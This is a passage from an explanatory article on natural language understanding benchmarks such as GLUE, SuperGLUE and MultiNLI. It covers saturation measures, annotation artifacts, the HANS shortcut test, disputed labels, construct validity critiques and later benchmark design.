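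The exponent α controls how much the size of the test set counts. In ordinary statistics it would be 1, so that every question counts fully. Akhtar and colleagues set it to 0.5, which replaces the number of questions with its square root, because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With an exponent of 1, the largest benchmarks would have such small standard errors that they would almost never count as saturated.

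### The same scores, saturated or not

BoolQ is a good test of how much this choice matters. The calculation below is not from Akhtar and colleagues, but it applies their formula to the BoolQ scores of the five systems in the table above. Those systems were the best on SuperGLUE overall, though not necessarily on BoolQ.

The highest score is 92.4% and the lowest is 90.5%, a spread of 1.9 points. With α at 0.5, the 3,245 questions count as about 57, so the standard error is 5.2 points, R is 0.36, and the index is high, at about 0.88. With α at 1, the standard error is 0.7 points, R is 2.7, and the index is very low, at about 0.0006.

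With the same scores, BoolQ moves from nearly the top of the scale to the bottom. If every question counts, the gap between the best and worst of these systems passes an ordinary significance test. At the default setting, "saturated" is therefore closer to meaning "the differences are small" than "the differences could be due to chance". Both are worth knowing about a benchmark, but the formal definition describes only whether the differences could be due to chance.

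BoolQ is typical in this respect. When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1 for all their benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing the saturation of two benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

The formula also leaves out half of the definition, because it substitutes the best score so far for the highest attainable one and so assumes that the top models are always at the ceiling. During WNLI's year at 65.1%, five systems with that score would have given the maximum index of 1, even though scores could still rise by over 30 points. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that saturation and stagnation are hard to separate in practice, because good estimates of the true ceiling are rare.

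### What 60 benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE and BoolQ, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. That count is for the default α and could be quite different under another setting, because many benchmarks change category with α.

Older benchmarks were more saturated, even after the researchers adjusted for how often other papers cited them. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated. This is partly a result of the formula, since adding questions lowers the standard error, and with it the index, even if no score changes. But larger tests also have a real advantage, because they can detect smaller differences.

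Akhtar and colleagues also report that benchmarks written or selected by experts resisted saturation better. But these benchmarks also differed in age from the others, which complicates the comparison. Similarly, multilingual benchmarks at first looked more durable than English ones mainly because they were newer.

Keeping the test data private made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did this, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. The result matters for GLUE and SuperGLUE, whose designers relied on hidden labels to keep the contest fair. A benchmark can also saturate without any cheating if models get better at it.

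### Saturated for which models?

Because the index depends on the top five models, a benchmark can be saturated for one group of systems and still show differences within another. Declerck and colleagues collected results for an early version of ChatGPT, which had not been fine-tuned on the tasks. It scored 86.8 on BoolQ, 64.6 on WiC and 58.0 on COPA, where guessing gives 50. At the time, the best fine-tuned systems had almost perfect scores on COPA.

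Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that the same score can support different conclusions about systems with different training histories. On this view, saturation is a reason to re-examine what a benchmark measures as well as to build a harder one.

The NYU datasets remain in use mainly for smaller models and for comparing training methods, as in *PEFT-Bench*. The developers of ModernBERT, an updated BERT-style model from December 2024, reported GLUE scores. The BabyLM contest, in which teams train models on at most 100 million words, has used tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, including MultiNLI. Such comparisons stay informative as long as the small models or methods get different scores, even if the largest systems no longer do.

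## Whether high scores showed understanding, and how benchmark design changed

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and language understanding can't be observed directly either. GLUE and SuperGLUE measure how many of a system's answers match the official labels. A researcher who concludes from a higher score that a system understands English better is assuming that the system used the meaning of the text to answer, that the labels are right, and that the chosen tasks represent understanding in general. Critics challenged all three assumptions.

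### Clues left by the crowdworkers

An early challenge came partly from the NYU group itself. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which Bowman co-authored, tested a simple text classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses without the premises. Nobody can tell whether one sentence follows from another without seeing both, so the classifier should have done no better than always guessing the most common label, which scores about 35%. It scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one. On the older SNLI dataset it scored 67%.

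The clues came from the way crowdworkers wrote. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is often to negate it, so words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. Workers who needed a sentence that might be true often added a reason, which made "because" a sign of the neutral label. For entailment, they often chose vaguer words, such as "some" or "various". These patterns, called annotation artifacts, let a system find the label without the intended reasoning, even when every label is correct.

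The classifier's score overstates how many questions the clues give away, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose that the classifier knew the answer to a share k of the matched questions and guessed the most common label for the rest:

k + (1 − k) × 0.354 = 0.539, so k ≈ 0.29

On this rough model, the clues settle about 29% of the questions.

To find out whether stronger systems used the same clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test questions into an easy part, which the classifier had answered correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. DIIN, one of the best inference networks of the time, scored 77.0% on the whole matched set, 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part. Some of that gap may be because the hard pairs are also harder to reason about. DIIN must have learned more than the classifier's clues, since 64.1% is still far above guessing, but its overall score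 overstated its ability to compare two sentences.

Deleting the easy questions would not solve the problem. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain in neutral and entailed sentences and become a clue to those labels instead.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

A model can also take a shortcut that uses both sentences. In MultiNLI, when all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, the answer is usually entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and only 261 that break it. A model could do well on such pairs by checking for shared words and ignoring their order.

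The HANS test has 30,000 sentence pairs that a program generated from templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but entailment is the right answer for only half of the pairs. A model that relies on shared words gets that half right and the rest wrong, whereas a model that is just weak at inference should make mistakes in both halves.

HANS covers three versions of the shortcut. The table gives an example of each, with the accuracy of two models on pairs where the shortcut fails. The BERT results are from McCoy and colleagues. The GPT-4 results are from *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 received instructions but no examples.

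| What the model matches | Premise | Sentence that does not follow | BERT (2019) | GPT-4 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any shared words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 16% | 100% |
| An unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 4% | 73.5% |
| A complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 16% | 80% |

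BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84% there and at least 95% on the HANS pairs where entailment was correct. This is the lopsided pattern expected from a model that uses the shortcut. Crowdworkers also found HANS difficult, scoring 76% overall, but they did about equally well whether or not entailment was correct. Three linguists scored 97%.

The training data seems to have been a large part of the problem. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to MultiNLI's training set, BERT answered almost every HANS question correctly. It may have partly memorised the templates, though. When they left some templates out of the extra training data, BERT's accuracy on those ranged from 0% to 100%.

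### Old failures and newer models

Bowman argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that researchers should be careful when they report how language systems fail, because citing the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones understates progress. The HANS result is a good example, because it didn't hold even for all versions of BERT. McCoy and colleagues had tested the smaller version, but the GLUE score of 80.5 came from the larger one. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned both on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. The smaller BERT scored 54% and the larger one 72%. RoBERTa-large, a later model about the size of the larger BERT but with better pretraining, scored 80%.

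These results favour the newer models but show a weakness in MultiNLI. The two versions of BERT scored only about two points apart on MultiNLI but 18 points apart on HANS, so MultiNLI barely reflected a large difference in how they handled word order. Training details also affected HANS scores. Using different training software, Bhargava and colleagues got an average of 69% on HANS from the smaller BERT, while its MultiNLI score hardly changed.

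Progress after that was uneven. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an experiment in which GPT-3, a far larger model than RoBERTa, did about as well as RoBERTa on HANS after both had trained on MultiNLI. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4, without any such training, did much better than BERT, but the chat model LLaMA2-13B correctly answered under 1% of the complete-clause pairs for which the shortcut fails. The smaller BERT also still has the original weakness, scoring 52.4% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning in *UNMASK* (2026).

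The most direct evidence on recent models comes from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), which took its premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 so that no model could have seen the test in training. Two language models wrote hypotheses in two styles. One style followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and the other avoided the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Eight other models scored between 93% and 98% on the pairs without these clues, so they could evidently do the inference without them.

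But they could use the clues too. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing was left:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (score on the full text − chance)

R was between 50 and 75 on the pairs in MultiNLI's style and between 37 and 57 on the others, and every model had a higher R on the MultiNLI-style pairs. When the pairs were reduced to their nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way had a higher R on the other pairs. The new pairs were fairly easy, partly because the researchers kept only those where volunteers agreed with the intended label, and most pairs were checked by only one volunteer. The comparison between the styles is therefore more informative than the high scores.

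Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score neither confirms nor refutes understanding. If a model can reach the same score by reasoning or by following clues, the score doesn't show which it did. Neither a high MultiNLI score nor the discovery of artifacts therefore proved whether a model understood language.

### Labels that people dispute

A score also depends on the official answers. When Warstadt and colleagues had PhD students judge 200 sentences from CoLA, the students' majority judgment differed from the published label on 26 of them (13%). A system that always agreed with the majority would be marked wrong on those 26.

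Inference datasets have a similar problem. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) cites a 2019 study in which Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found that about 20% of examples across several inference datasets were significantly ambiguous. Some disagreements over labels come from careless labelling or vague instructions, but others come from reasonable differences in how people read a sentence.

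One MultiNLI question pairs the premise "Sorry but that's how it is." with the hypothesis "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it." The official label is contradiction, presumably because the first speaker says sorry. Of 100 people who later labelled the pair, 48 chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) used this larger set of judgments to check about 1,500 MultiNLI questions, and the majority choice differed from the official label for 32% of them. These questions were harder than average, so the rate for the whole dataset is probably lower.

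The new labels raised the score of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B on these questions from 64.0% to 69.7%. Madaan and colleagues also examined 40 of its predictions, mainly ones marked wrong, and found every one at least somewhat open to interpretation. A high-scoring model can therefore lose points for answers that many people would accept.

Ambiguous examples can also raise a model's score, as they may have done on Quora's question pairs. Bowman and Dahl point out that a model trained on how labellers usually answer such examples may outscore every individual person without understanding the text any better than they do.

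### Can a handful of tasks stand for language understanding?

Even with perfect labels and no artifacts, GLUE would test only nine tasks and SuperGLUE eight. SuperGLUE's designers nevertheless described it as "a general-purpose evaluation of language understanding". In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no dataset can provide such an evaluation. The title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, but has an arbitrary mixture of rooms and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

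Raji and colleagues start from the fact that any benchmark is finite and specific, whereas people use language in an open-ended range of situations. A score on a limited set of tasks could still be good evidence of general ability if the designers had chosen the tasks systematically, for example from a theory of what understanding requires. Raji and colleagues find no such theory behind GLUE or SuperGLUE, whose designers chose tasks from other researchers' suggestions, partly on practical grounds. The tasks largely leave out pragmatics, which is how people work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. They also cover only written English, with no link to physical objects or to another person in a conversation.

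They also object that the suites mix knowledge of language with knowledge of the world. Grammar and logical words work much the same way on any subject, but facts about the world have no natural limit. If a model fails a question that needs both, its score doesn't show which it lacked.

On its own, the point about finite tests is too broad, since it would count against every school examination. The point about selection is stronger, because without a reason to think that the nine tasks are representative, nobody knows how far a good result extends beyond them. Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE can show whether a model generalises across the included tasks, and that testing whether knowledge carries over from one task to another is a potentially well-defined aim. They object to larger claims, such as Microsoft's description of DeBERTa's SuperGLUE result as "an important milestone toward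 general AI". They recommend benchmarks for concrete tasks, and other methods, such as systematic test suites and error analysis, for studying broader abilities.

### Bowman and Dahl's four requirements

Bowman and George Dahl of Google wrote that benchmarking for language understanding was "broken", but they wanted to repair it rather than give up on broad tests. They set out four requirements for benchmarks.

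The first is validity, meaning that if one system clearly beats another on a benchmark, it should also do better on any other reasonable test of the same task in the same kind of text. Models with similar MultiNLI scores did very differently on HANS, which makes it a useful check of validity. Bowman and Dahl say they know of no simple way to establish that a benchmark is valid, but they suggest that experts could add examples to crowdsourced data to fill gaps and offset artifacts.

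They also ask for reliable labels. Designers can have several people check each example and discard the ambiguous ones, or they can have models predict the share of people who choose each answer. The second option keeps ambiguous examples, so the test covers more of the language, but it needs many more judgments per example.

Their third requirement is statistical power, meaning enough questions to detect an improvement that matters. An increase from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, and so does an increase from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl say that detecting the smaller increase takes about a hundred times as much data. A simple calculation that treats the two systems' errors as independent gives a factor of about 12, but even that is expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 inference questions with ten labels each would cost over $1 million if annotators were paid $15 an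 hour.

Finally, Bowman and Dahl argue that a benchmark should not reward social bias. Because nobody can list every harmful bias, they propose separate bias tests alongside the main score. Researchers' habits were as much an obstacle to measuring bias as the design of the test. SuperGLUE required entrants to run its Winogender diagnostic, but most papers that reported SuperGLUE scores omitted the result.

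### Questions written to fool a model

The Dynabench project used another solution, adversarial data collection. People write questions to fool a chosen model, and the questions it gets wrong form the test. When models improve, people can write new questions to fool them, so the test stays difficult. According to Bowman and Dahl, the reasons given in the project's documentation were that fixed benchmarks saturate, contain artifacts, encourage researchers to overfit (to tune their systems to one test) and can mislead.

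Bowman and Dahl agreed with the complaints about benchmarks but disagreed with the remedy of selecting examples that a model gets wrong. They argued that this can leave skills the model already has untested, even if those skills are essential to the task. It can also reward a system for being different from that model rather than better.

For example, suppose that model A answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its 100 errors become the new test. Model B also gets 900 right but shares only 10 of A's errors. Model C gets 920 right, and all 80 of its errors are among A's. On the new test B scores 90% and C scores 20%, although C scores higher on the full set.

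Some evidence nevertheless suggests that adversarial collection reduces artifacts. Adversarial NLI (ANLI), co-written by Adina Williams of MultiNLI and Douwe Kiela of SentEval, among others, collected examples this way over three rounds. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone, it scored 54.3% on MultiNLI but only 42% to 43% on ANLI. When they deleted the nouns, models that answered without first writing out their reasoning kept 36% to 72% of their advantage over guessing on MultiNLI, compared with 14% to 29% on ANLI. These results support Dynabench's position on artifacts, but they don't settle whether an adversarially collected test covers the whole task. As a compromise, Bowman and Dahl suggested using ordinary benchmarks routinely and holding adversarial contests occasionally.

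### Later benchmarks and common practice

Later benchmarks addressed different parts of these criticisms. BLiMP, from Warstadt, Bowman and others, continued CoLA's work on grammar with pairs of nearly identical sentences. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so it doesn't need labelled training data, which could teach it the labellers' habits. MMLU widened the range of tasks with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench did so with more than 200 tasks from hundreds of contributors. HELM reports measures such as robustness, bias and efficiency alongside accuracy. Specialists wrote and checked the difficult science questions in GPQA, which Bowman also worked on. This helps make the labels reliable but limits the size of the test. GPQA has 448 questions, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

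Practice across the field improved less clearly. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined the ability they were meant to measure, although nearly half of those definitions were of disputed concepts. Only 53.4% had evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the design reflected what users want.

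GLUE and SuperGLUE both had human baselines, but this good practice did not become standard. Only 32.4% of the reviewed benchmarks compared their results with a human baseline, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare systems. The review includes too few papers from 2018 and 2019 to show whether these shares rose or fell after GLUE. The percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.
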